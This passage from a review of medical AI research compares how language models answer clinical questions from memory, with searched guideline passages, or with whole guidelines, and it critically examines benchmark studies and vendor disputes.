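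The searches by Kim and colleagues and by Lewis and colleagues differ in ways that probably explain most of the gap between 40.7% and 99.1%. Questions in the Yale-led study needed almost ten facts each on average, and the search covered 23.9 million PubMed articles, 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, textbooks, and 723,000 guideline passages from nine organisations. Guidelines made up only about 1.3% of this collection, so the study shows how a broad medical search performs and cannot give a rate for guideline search. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer, a mistake that a collection of guidelines alone would avoid.

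Full-text retrieval can miss a guideline passage when its wording differs from the question's. A clinician may describe symptoms, while the relevant passage names a disease that the question never mentions. *R2MED* (2025) is a benchmark of such questions, which require a clinical inference to find the right documents. The best retriever scored 31.43 out of 100 on a measure that rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the results, and reranking did not always help.

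GPT-4o cited only 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama only 27.4%. More than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were irrelevant. Some references matched no retrieved passage (11.1% of GPT-4o's and 34.5% of Llama's). The team looked up a sample of these and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed.

Retrieval also made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o responses with no factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0% (12 fewer of 200 answers), and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of necessary facts that the answers included fell by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5.3 for Llama. The annotators did not know which answers had used retrieval. They agreed only moderately on what was factual (an alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the smaller differences may be noise.

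When the search found support for a fact and Llama cited it, answers covered the fact more completely with retrieval than without (57.1% against 51.9%). When the search found no support, completeness fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it. The model apparently left out facts it would have included from memory. For the patient at 38, a search that finds the metformin dose but misses the section on SGLT2 inhibitors could produce an answer that omits the second drug, even if the model would have mentioned it without retrieval. This comparison is observational, and facts that are hard to find may also be harder to state.

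### Repairing the search

Kim and colleagues then tried two known remedies. The first, query rewriting, has the model answer the question without documents and uses its reasoning as the search text, so a list of symptoms turns into a passage that names likely diseases. The second is a filter that discards irrelevant passages. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgements and used it to filter the top 256 results.

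They tested the combination on 2,374 questions from five medical examinations and benchmarks that they had not used to design it. The table shows the average accuracy across the five, in per cent.

| Model | No retrieval | Conventional retrieval | Rewritten query and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
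| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

Conventional retrieval lowered accuracy for six of the nine models. The repaired version was more accurate every time, but the two strongest models did best with no documents. GPT-4o's half-point gain over no retrieval could be due to chance (95% interval −0.8 to 1.9). On 1,278 published clinical cases from the *JAMA* journals, conventional retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score by five points, and the repairs recovered four of them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ended five points above its score without retrieval. It also put a correct diagnosis first 10.5 points more often on 2,019 dermatology records from Yale's hospitals.

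For Llama-3.1-8B, the filter alone raised the score 3.9 points above the score without retrieval, the rewritten query alone raised it 4.8, and the two together raised it 6.6. But the rewritten query depends on the model's first guess. In one paediatric case the model initially suspected parvovirus, and the search returned nothing on ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis. Experts who checked 27 of the *JAMA* cases found that the filter and rewritten query had raised the coverage of necessary facts from 33.6% to 41.1%, but that 36.3% of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant.

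The pattern across models may arise because strong models can already answer most of what these benchmarks test, so retrieved text adds little and can distract them. Kim and colleagues make this point, and note that benchmarks rarely cover recently updated guidelines or a hospital's own protocols. Retrieval should help more with these, and Bergamaschi and colleagues found better adherence when models had the right guideline.

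### Putting the whole guideline in the prompt

The alternative to searching is to give the model the entire document. *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion*, by Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues, compared the two approaches on a Canadian guideline for concussion in children. GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions and cited recommendations by number. In one condition it received the full guideline, and in the others only the top three or five recommendations from a combined keyword and embedding search. The scores measure the recommendations the model cited, averaged over the questions.

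| Condition | Recall | Precision | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full guideline | 100% | 100% | 45 s |
| Top 3 | 36.0% | 100% | 25 s |
| Top 5 | 47.3% | 78.9% | 25 s |

No condition produced a citation to a nonexistent recommendation. This check is weaker than the one Kim and colleagues made, because a real recommendation can still be the wrong one to cite.

Much of the gap in recall probably comes from the small k. With three recommendations in the prompt (k = 3), everything the model cited was correct. If it cited all three each time, a recall of 36% implies that a typical question called for about eight recommendations (3 / 0.36 = 8.3), so no search that returns only three could do much better. The result for k = 5 fits this estimate, since 78.9% of five is 3.9 correct citations, and 3.9 out of 8.3 is 47%. The pilot did not test a k of 10 or 20, which would have been a fairer comparison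 with the full document.

The perfect score for the full guideline also calls for caution, because Issaoui and colleagues had no independent answer key. They reconstructed the correct set of recommendations for each question from an earlier chatbot's answer, adding those a clinician had marked as missing and removing those marked as wrong. They acknowledge that these sets may partly reflect the chatbot's answers. The clinicians had helped to write the guideline, and only one of them reviewed each question. The pilot shows that a small fixed k can leave out most of the recommendations needed to answer a question, but with one guideline, one model and 52 questions, it gives no reliable estimate of how often full-document prompting fails.

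A single guideline fits easily into the prompt of a current model, but a library may not. The 300 NICE guidelines contain about 2.9 million words, or nearly 4 million tokens, and no model in that study accepted a prompt longer than one million tokens. Models also make more errors with longer prompts. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 points across 11 models when the prompt grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. The average NICE guideline is around 13,000 tokens, well below that range.

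In practice, a person or a system has to pick the guideline first. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly always managed this for treatment scenarios. For differential diagnosis, where the condition is still unknown, its choice of up to five titles included the right one in only 56.1% of scenarios. Choosing more than three titles helped little because the extra guidelines added competing advice to the prompt. According to *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026), earlier comparisons tend to favour long prompts when resources permit and retrieval when cost matters, although recent studies contradict one another.

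### Do models make poor use of what they retrieve?

Kim and colleagues traced most of the problem to the search, but Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) attributed it to the model that reads the results. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, they tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten medical question sets, combining four search methods with four collections: PubMed abstracts, textbooks, Yahoo Answers and an archive of online consultations with doctors. None of the collections consisted of guidelines, and the study did not use a reranker.

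They report that retrieval typically changed scores by no more than one or two points. The gains fit that range, with a best average gain of 1.18 points out of 100 on open-ended questions, but the losses on multiple-choice questions were larger. Mistral-7B fell from 75.7% to 68.6% with PubMed abstracts, and even Llama-3.1-70B lost 4.1 points with the online consultations.

The main measure for open-ended answers was ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words an answer shares with a reference answer. It is a poor test of medical accuracy, because an answer with the wrong metformin dose may differ from the right one by a single number. It could also easily miss a real improvement. The clearest gain came where the collection matched the questions. On questions experts had written from PubMed papers, abstracts raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 21.65 to 27.43.

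From these results, Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the models' weak use of evidence. To test this, they selected 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which a language model judged that every search method had returned enough information to answer, which is close to an oracle condition. If all the models used evidence poorly, accuracy should have barely changed. But BM25 retrieval raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 41% to 66% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 41% to 58%. Mistral-7B gained five points and Qwen2.5-72B fell from 38% to 35%, though both changes are well within chance for 100 questions. So the Llama models used good evidence when they had it, and the Qwen models apparently did not.

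Unrelated documents had a more consistent effect. When the team mixed 20 of them into the results, Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 66% to 26%, well below its score without any documents, and every other model also fell below its own baseline. This supports the idea that these models read poorly, in the specific sense that they struggle to ignore irrelevant text, a problem that a more precise search would reduce. The team also concedes in the paper's conclusion that its experiments did not directly measure how models use evidence.

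In Kim and colleagues' study, the search returned support for about 41 of every 100 facts that an answer needed, and GPT-4o cited support for about 31. The search therefore lost roughly 59, and the model's selection lost about 10 more. The 10 is approximate because the model may have used a passage without citing it. The concussion pilot also suggests that search is the larger problem, because the same model cited far more of the right recommendations once it had the whole guideline. Banerjee and colleagues also concluded that retrieval was the limiting step for their news questions, although they made the reading task easier by guaranteeing that the right articles were in the long prompt.

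Newer models still make reading errors, however. Masimov and colleagues reviewed 606 claims that their checker had rejected and found that 235 agreed with the guideline. Given the same passages, GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the checker, also wrongly rejected 113 of those 235. Either the model misread dense text full of thresholds, or the five short passages lacked the context needed to judge the claims.

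## How much does the right guideline text improve an answer?

In November 2026, Bergamaschi and colleagues at Google measured how much the right guideline text improved the answers of seven Gemini models. The models answered the same clinical scenarios from memory, with web results, with guidance they had picked themselves, and with the correct guidance already in the prompt.

### Adherence with and without the right monograph

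The team started with 436 BMJ Best Practice monographs, each on one condition or topic. Of these, 354 were US editions and 82 were International editions of the same topics. A Gemini model converted each US monograph into four structured records. Three were lists, one each of competing diagnoses, tests and complications. The fourth was a treatment decision tree that branches on severity, other illnesses and the response to earlier drugs. The model then wrote patient scenarios with answer keys, each based on a single list item or branch, and automated checks compared them with the monograph. The team drew 3,200 of the 32,621 scenarios that passed, 800 for each kind of record.

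Each model answered every scenario five times in each of eight configurations. For web search, the model wrote its own queries and read snippets from the top two Google results for each. In another configuration, it wrote four drafts and merged them. When it picked its own guidance, it chose up to five titles from a list of the 354 US ones and read either the full monographs or the structured records, called excerpts. In the oracle conditions, the team supplied either the monograph the scenario was based on or only the excerpt for the task. The table shows adherence, the percentage of plans that earned the top grade, for three of the models.

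| What the model received | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 71.6 | 74.8 | 83.1 |
| Web search | 71.9 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| Four merged drafts | 74.4 | 77.2 | 84.1 |
| Web search and four merged drafts | 74.5 | 79.7 | 84.6 |
| Monographs it chose | 73.2 | 82.1 | 88.9 |
| Excerpts it chose | 78.5 | 86.2 | 91.3 |
| The right monograph (oracle) | 77.5 | 87.0 | 92.4 |
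| The right excerpt (oracle) | 86.1 | 93.0 | 96.2 |

For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the right excerpt raised adherence by 13 points and cut the number of plans that fell short by more than three-quarters. Web search and merged drafts together added only 1.5 points. Most of the gain came from a drop in plans with a clinically significant omission or a poor choice, from 9.4% to 2.2%. In this test, the excerpt mostly filled gaps in care. Dangerous errors were already rare, at 0.49% without any source and 0.18% with the excerpt.

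The weakest model with the right excerpt (86.1%) scored higher than the strongest one with web search and merged drafts (84.6%). But the excerpt did little to close the gap between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite trailed 3.8 Flash by 11.5 points when both answered from memory and by 10 when both had the excerpt. When Flash Lite had to choose among full monographs, it scored only 1.6 points higher than it did from memory.

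Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right title for 97.3% of scenarios about treatment, 88.8% of those about tests, 88.0% of those about complications and 56.1% of those about differential diagnosis, an average of 82.6%. Yet its adherence was only 3.5 points lower with the monographs it chose than with the oracle. One likely reason is that most of the misses were in differential diagnosis, where the guideline text was least needed because the strongest models already reached about 90% from memory. Another is that only the monograph behind the scenario counted as right, so a sensible alternative counted as a miss.

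When the model could choose only one title, it picked the right one 58.3% of the time and still reached 87.0% adherence, about four points above its score from memory.

### Why excerpts beat whole monographs

Every model did better with excerpts than with full monographs. A monograph covers many kinds of patient, and a rule meant for one kind can lead the model to a wrong answer about another. In one scenario, a patient has nerve pain from the lower back, a measurably weak foot and a reduced ankle reflex. These signs call for an MRI straight away, but the rule for uncomplicated back pain is to wait six weeks. With the excerpt, Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended the MRI in most runs. With the full monograph, it usually put off the scan or advised against it because it applied the rule for uncomplicated pain.

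Gemini 3.8 Flash sorted its own remaining errors into four groups, and no clinician checked the sorting. Some errors were much more common with the full monograph than with the excerpt. Plans used a wrong threshold or a rule for another subgroup in 1.99% of answers with the monograph and 0.82% with the excerpt, and they left out a secondary check, such as a scan for an associated tumour, in 2.55% and 0.96%. The difference was smaller for missing first-line treatments or tests (1.49% against 1.01%).

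The excerpt also had gaps. In a scenario about testing a patient with Crohn's disease and a perianal fistula (an abscess-like channel near the anus), the model with the excerpt ordered every scan but missed the antibiotics, because only the treatment section lists them. With the full monograph, it included them.

Two features of the design probably inflated the excerpts' advantage over full monographs. The team, not the model, chose the excerpt for the right task, and a real search can't count on that help. When the model chose its own excerpts, the advantage shrank from 3.8 points to 2.4. The scenarios and answer keys also came from the same structured records that served as excerpts, so the excerpts were closer to the answer keys than the monographs were.

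The whole guideline beat retrieval in the concussion pilot by Issaoui and colleagues, but that pilot retrieved too few recommendations to cover most answers. The Google excerpts usually contained everything the model needed. Shorter context helps if the removed text is irrelevant to the patient, and the two studies differ mainly in how well their methods removed only irrelevant text.

The study doesn't settle whether a graph or passages work better either, because the structured excerpts were also shorter than the prose monographs and had been pre-selected.

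### Updated, outdated and wrong-region guidance

To build a test of newer guidance, Bergamaschi and colleagues compared US monographs from December 2025 with the versions of September 2026. They found substantive changes in 140 topics and wrote 630 scenarios in which the old and new advice lead to different decisions. In one, a 57-year-old man has mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The older guidance recommended medication only at a risk of 10% or more, so he would have received lifestyle advice alone. The 2025 US guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he should now start a drug as well.

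From memory, the seven models followed the new guidance in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search added 4.6 percentage points and the updated monograph added 15.0. The outdated monograph lowered every model's score well below its score from memory.

The regional test used 731 pairs of scenarios in which the US and International editions recommend different care for the same patient. For example, US guidance recommends a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) for adults aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, whatever their calculated cardiovascular risk. The International edition, which follows British advice here, recommends routinely offering one only when the ten-year risk is at least 10%. A 46-year-old woman with diabetes and a risk of 4.5% would start a statin in the United States but not in Britain.

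The models scored 11.1 points lower on the International versions than on the US versions, even though the prompt named the country where the patient lived. They sometimes used British terms, such as 999 for an ambulance, while applying US thresholds. Web search raised International scores by 4.2 points and lowered US scores by 0.4. Giving the models the matching guideline edition raised International adherence by 18.9 points, to 77.0%, and US adherence reached 82.4%. Giving them the edition for the other region lowered scores below the memory baseline for all seven models.

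The drops show that models will follow a text that contradicts their training, which hospitals need if a model is to apply local protocols. But it also means the wrong edition can be worse than no guideline at all, a failure researchers call over-deference. The prompt probably encouraged this by describing even the outdated text as "the relevant clinical guideline". A retrieval system can reduce the risk by storing each document's date and region and filtering on them before it searches. For the patient with an eGFR of 38, a US passage could lead the model to rule out starting metformin even if the patient lives in Britain.

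Even with the correct edition, about 14% of answers fell short of the new guidance, with 18% falling short on the US versions and 23% on the International ones. These tests supplied full monographs, so some of the remaining errors may have the same cause as the missed MRI. The team did not report a test with excerpts here.

### The answer key came from the same source

BMJ Best Practice supplied the scenarios, the answer keys and the text in the oracle conditions, so the 13-point gain combines corrected mistakes with cases where the model switched from one acceptable treatment to the one BMJ prefers. The grading scale allows for equivalent choices, which limits the second effect but cannot remove it. The scores are weak evidence of how a model with this text would do on questions written from another guideline.

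Google also tested its own models, all seven from the smaller Flash and Flash Lite lines, and its parent company, Alphabet, funded the study. Gemini models wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, and specialists did not audit the individual scenarios. Because BMJ licenses the monographs, the team cannot release the scenarios, so outside researchers cannot rerun the test on other companies' models. They can reproduce the method with other guidelines, since the paper includes its prompts.

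The automated grader's agreement with doctors on 178 of 200 plans is also weaker evidence than it seems. The doctors made their ratings by confirming or correcting scores from an earlier version of the grader, and the team then adjusted the grader's instructions to match those ratings. Most of the plans were good, which makes agreement easy. Of the 41 plans that doctors rated as minor or moderate deviations, the grader put 27 in the same category. Only one plan had a major deviation, so the grader's ability to spot dangerous advice is largely untested.

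High adherence scores may partly reflect long answers. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 of the scenarios and scored 50.5% for adherence on their own, then 70.0% after reading a Gemini recommendation and revising their plans. Bergamaschi and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is the better clinician. More than half of these scenarios concerned hospital or specialist care, and the answer key penalises a missing test more than an unnecessary one. Doctors write short notes, while a model can easily list every test in the textbook. No group revised its plans without the model's advice, so some of the 19.5-point gain may come from simply reconsidering the plans.

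Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who don't share Google's stake in Gemini, also found that models struggle to apply a guideline they are given, and concluded that reliable decision support remains challenging for current models. For *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, they built 42,353 cases from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines, gave 16 models the guideline, and scored both the answer and the sequence of decisions leading to it. The cases came from the same guidelines the models received, which is also the main weakness of the Google study, but the test is a useful check on the 96.2% score because it is strict about intermediate steps.

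### German guidelines for oral cancer and stroke

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested models from four other developers, each with and without the German guideline for cancer of the mouth. This 156-page document is in the country's highest quality class, S3. The team wrote 50 questions from the guideline. Most asked for a fact (22) or for the strength of a recommendation (17), and only five described a patient.

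In the guideline condition, the system cut the document into passages of about 400 tokens, combined keyword and embedding search, reranked the results and gave the model the best five. The search found the right section for 92% of questions. Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer had no model in the test, compared each answer with the guideline's answer and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. It also flagged answers with a hallucination, defined as a claim that contradicts the reference answer or established knowledge, or invents specifics.

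| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | Gain (95% interval) | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% |
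| GPT-5-chat | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% |
| All five | | | 0.64 (0.47 to 0.80) | 42% → 4% |

The accuracy gain was large for the three weaker models and could be due to chance for the two stronger ones. Hallucinations fell sharply for all five. The accuracy pattern was less clear on 25 further questions from the same guideline, where DeepSeek gained as much as the weaker models (1.24 points) and GPT-5 gained 0.64. The gain depends on how much of the answer a model can give without the guideline, and a model that is strong on one set of questions may not be on another. Scores near the top of a five-point scale also leave less room to improve.

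With the guideline, all five models ended within 0.14 points of each other, but the Gemini models stayed about ten points apart even with the right excerpt. The questions probably explain the difference. When the answer is a sentence in the guideline, a small model can copy it about as well as a large one. A patient scenario also requires the model to identify which rule applies, and retrieval does not give it that ability.

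Vollmer and colleagues removed all citations to hide from the three expert raters which answers had used the guideline, but the raters still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. The team therefore treats the expert ratings as supporting evidence only, although they gave nearly the same average gain (0.61). The automated judge isn't fully independent either, because the team validated it against those same experts. Answers with the guideline were much shorter (264 words on average against 484) and the gain remained after an adjustment for length, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding longer answers.

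The drop in hallucinations from 42% to 4% is probably too large to be an artefact, and similar drops occurred on the 25 further questions (32% to 1%) and on 20 questions about a second guideline (40% to 4%). The starting rate of 42% is harder to trust. In an earlier round, human reviewers flagged only 1.3% to 11.3% of answers. For Mistral without the guideline, they flagged 1.3%, while the judge later flagged 36%. The prompt also asked for recommendation grades where possible, which a model without the guideline had to recall or guess, and a wrong guess would count as a hallucination. The rate could be much lower for ordinary clinical questions that don't ask for a grade.

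The team also gave one model, DeepSeek, the correct section directly. After an ordinary search, its accuracy was 4.44 and 2% of its answers contained a hallucination. With the correct section, accuracy rose to 4.96 and no answer contained a hallucination. Although the search had a 92% success rate, supplying the correct section still improved accuracy by about half a point.

An earlier German study found a larger effect with older models. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*) tested four models on 85 questions they wrote about two guidelines, one on narrowed neck arteries and one on acute stroke. Two specialists rated 20.0% of GPT-4o-mini's answers correct without the guidelines and 57.6% with them, while the share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. The best model with retrieval, Claude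 3.5 Sonnet, got 70.6% correct. One member of the team reviewed the 50 wrong answers that the four models gave with retrieval and attributed 40 to the retrieval step. In some of these, the system had retrieved text about stents for a question about surgery, or a table it could not read.

Both German studies found large gains, while Kim and colleagues found slight losses with a much broader search. The German systems searched one or two guidelines that the questions were about, so even a weak search had a good chance of finding useful text.

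### What guidelines leave out

Bergamaschi et al. and Vollmer et al. wrote each question from a guideline, so every question has an answer in its guideline. A question from a clinic may have no answer in the guidelines, and then even a perfect search would return nothing useful.

Rare diseases are the clearest gap in guideline coverage. The European Union counts a disease as rare if it affects no more than 1 in 2,000 people, and over 6,000 such diseases together affect about 30 million people in Europe. In *Guidelines or Other Guidance Documents for Rare Diseases in the Netherlands* (2026), Hieltjes, Gaasterland and colleagues explain that the Dutch national funding criteria exclude almost all of these diseases, partly because fewer than five centres treat most of the patients. In their test cases, the Netherlands did produce a national guideline on physical training for spinal muscular atrophy,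 a genetic disease that weakens muscles, because physiotherapists across the country supervise the training. For Barth syndrome, which a single Dutch centre treats, the experts chose to write a care pathway, which a search over national guidelines would miss.

A guideline panel may also have little to recommend for a rare disease. *Hospital administrators as forgotten partners in rare disease care* reports that more than 90% of rare diseases have no treatment approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

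Guidelines also have gaps for patients with several illnesses, a far larger group. Multimorbidity, meaning two or more long-term conditions, affects 43% of people in North America, according to *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*. Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 NICE guidelines in *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions*. All but one gave some advice on other conditions a patient might have, but only 11 explicitly mentioned multiple long-term conditions and none had a section on them.

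The team also counted pairs of conditions. The guidelines mentioned 120 of 397 possible pairs (30%) when both conditions affected the same organ system, and 259 of 3,859 (7%) when they affected different systems. The team points out that not every pair needs its own advice, so not all of the unmentioned pairs are gaps in guidance. Joint guidelines do exist for diabetes with kidney disease, the combination in the patient with an eGFR of 38. If the same patient also had a lung disease and depression, a system would have to combine several documents written by panels that did not consult each other.

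Combining guidelines can do harm. The scoping review *Clinical decision-making and care pathways for people with multiple long-term conditions* describes a study in which strictly applying five NICE guidelines to two hypothetical patients led to adverse outcomes. The trials behind guidelines often exclude older people and those with other illnesses, so the evidence may not fit these patients.

*Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, gives the example of a patient in a prescribing cascade, where one drug's side effect leads to a prescription for another. The right step was to lower the dose of furosemide, a drug that increases urination, but OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions, gave an explicitly guideline-directed answer that recommended raising it. The paper also notes that guidelines rarely suggest alternatives for patients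 who do not take their medicines as prescribed.

Recent trials are missing from guidelines because updates take a long time. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a method in which language models help experts revise a guideline, and the group that worked without the models needed substantial time and staff. Vollmer and colleagues ran their paired test in July 2026 with an oral-cancer guideline from March 2021. The models with retrieval were therefore rewarded for repeating advice more than five years old, and a model that cited a newer trial could have lost points for contradicting the reference answer.

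Point-of-care references change faster. BMJ revised 283 of its US topics in the nine months between Google's two copies, and made substantive changes to 140 of them, about 40% of the US collection. A copy of a frequently updated reference goes out of date within a year, so a system needs to refresh its documents as well as search them.

Some common conditions lack a guideline because no panel has taken them up, or because their guidance is spread over other documents. Pretorius and colleagues looked for NICE guidelines on 60 long-term conditions that matter in hospital care and found no specific one for 20 of them, including Ménière's disease, an inner-ear disorder. For many of the 20, they could use a related document, such as the atrial fibrillation guideline for heart rhythm disorders in general. A retrieval system could find such a document, but it would contain only part of the information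 needed to answer a question about the condition.

Publishers present these gaps as a reason to buy their products. In a white paper, BMJ argues that even the largest guideline bodies cover a limited number of diseases, while a knowledge graph can cover far more and be updated continuously. It also says that guidelines are especially scarce for questions about diagnosis. The point about limited coverage fits the independent findings. But BMJ sells a knowledge graph, and its claim that the graph fills the gaps is a sales argument until someone measures both on the same questions. BMJ Group's *BMJ Best Practice expands U.S. comorbidity decision support across 75 topics* (2026) announces advice for patients with several conditions, but covering more topics does not show that the advice for any particular combination is right.

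## What does a model know without retrieval, and where does its memory fail?

When no guideline covers a condition, a medical assistant may have only what its model learned in training. Current models retain a great deal of that training. In June 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that three general-purpose models had outscored two clinical tools that rely on retrieval.

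### General-purpose models against clinical tools

The clinical tools were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant from the makers of the UpToDate reference. Dennstädt's news article in *Medicine* describes the study's three tests. Each system answered 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items and 100 anonymised questions that doctors at NYU Langone had put to the hospital's own GPT model during their work. Twelve doctors rated the answers to the NYU Langone doctors' questions from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The team added the AI summary in Google Search to this last test because doctors see it every day.

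| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (0–100) | Doctors' rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

Claude answered three more of the 500 MedQA questions correctly than OpenEvidence, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between the groups is clearer on the other two tests. The doctors found no statistically significant difference in safety, although their comments on OpenEvidence often mentioned missing content. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the real questions, against 1% to 3% for the general models. If the doctors gave every refusal the minimum score of 1, the tool's other answers averaged about 3.7, as good as Gemini's.

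The study compared finished products, so it can't show whether retrieval helped or hurt. As TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* points out, the companies don't publish which base models their tools use or how they train them. A clinical tool could score lower because of an older base model, poor search or short answers. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, tested each model with and without retrieval, and found that retrieval slightly worsened the performance of the strongest ones.

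### The replies, and a study with the opposite result

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper and publish an apology. OpenEvidence said the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, a senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal's rules require.

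The more substantial objection was contamination. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so a general model may have seen the answers in training. The journal's peer reviewers had raised the same concern, and the team created the 100-question test in response. Contamination can't easily explain the general models' lead on that test, because its questions came from private hospital use. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that nobody else could reproduce it and that it had no rigorous reference standard. The researchers had published their rubric and some sample questions but not the whole set. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who took no part in the study, told Spichak that the doctors' ratings probably favoured the general models because those models write more fluently. She and Adam Rodman, another outside expert, still found the 100-question test the most convincing part of the study.

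Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September 2026, a few weeks after Spichak's article, OpenEvidence's new Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA. MedQA was one of the two benchmarks the company had criticised.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite result with real questions from OpenEvidence's own users. In 1,156 comparisons covering 620 questions, 149 doctors, matched by specialty, judged pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 without knowing which system had written them. The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

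OpenEvidence sent out the surveys and, according to Spichak, paid the doctors, though none of the researchers work for the company. About half of the doctors (52.3%) had OpenEvidence accounts. The tool also won among doctors without accounts, but by a smaller margin. Every system came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. On a sample of HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1 points.

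Each study took its real questions from doctors who used one side's product, a GPT model at NYU in one study and OpenEvidence in the other. People learn to ask a tool the kind of question it answers well, which may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. The studies also tested different general models, with only Gemini 3.1 Pro appearing in both.

Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, and its ranking of the four systems correlated negatively with the doctors' ranking (−0.2). This is a reason to be cautious about the HealthBench part of the NYU study, where a panel of three AI models graded the answers.

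### Which HealthBench?

The NYU study reports a HealthBench score of 88.0 for GPT-5.2. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru measured 46.5 for the same model on the full HealthBench set and 90.9 on the Consensus subset, with a confidence interval that includes 88.0. The NYU score is therefore almost certainly for the Consensus subset. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru add that no model could score 88 on the full set, since the benchmark's own ideal answers score about 47.

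Their added argument is weaker than the match in scores, because a model can beat the ideal answers. OpenAI published scores for seven older models on both sets, and its o3 reached 59.8 on the full set. But the same figures support the main conclusion. The seven models ranged from 32.0 to 59.8 on the full set, but only from 82.6 to 92.8 on Consensus. GPT-4o, the weakest on the full set, still scored 88.7 on Consensus, about the same as the much newer GPT-5.2 in the NYU study. A Consensus score in the high eighties is therefore a poor measure of how much medicine a model has learned.

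The mistaken scale doesn't change the ranking of the five systems, since all of them answered the same items. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru could not check the ranking because the clinical tools have no interface for automated tests. Their MedQA score for GPT-5.2 (90.0%) was lower than the NYU team's 94.2% and would put the model level with OpenEvidence. They found that web search made no difference to the score, and they attribute the drop to changes in the model over the four months between the two tests.

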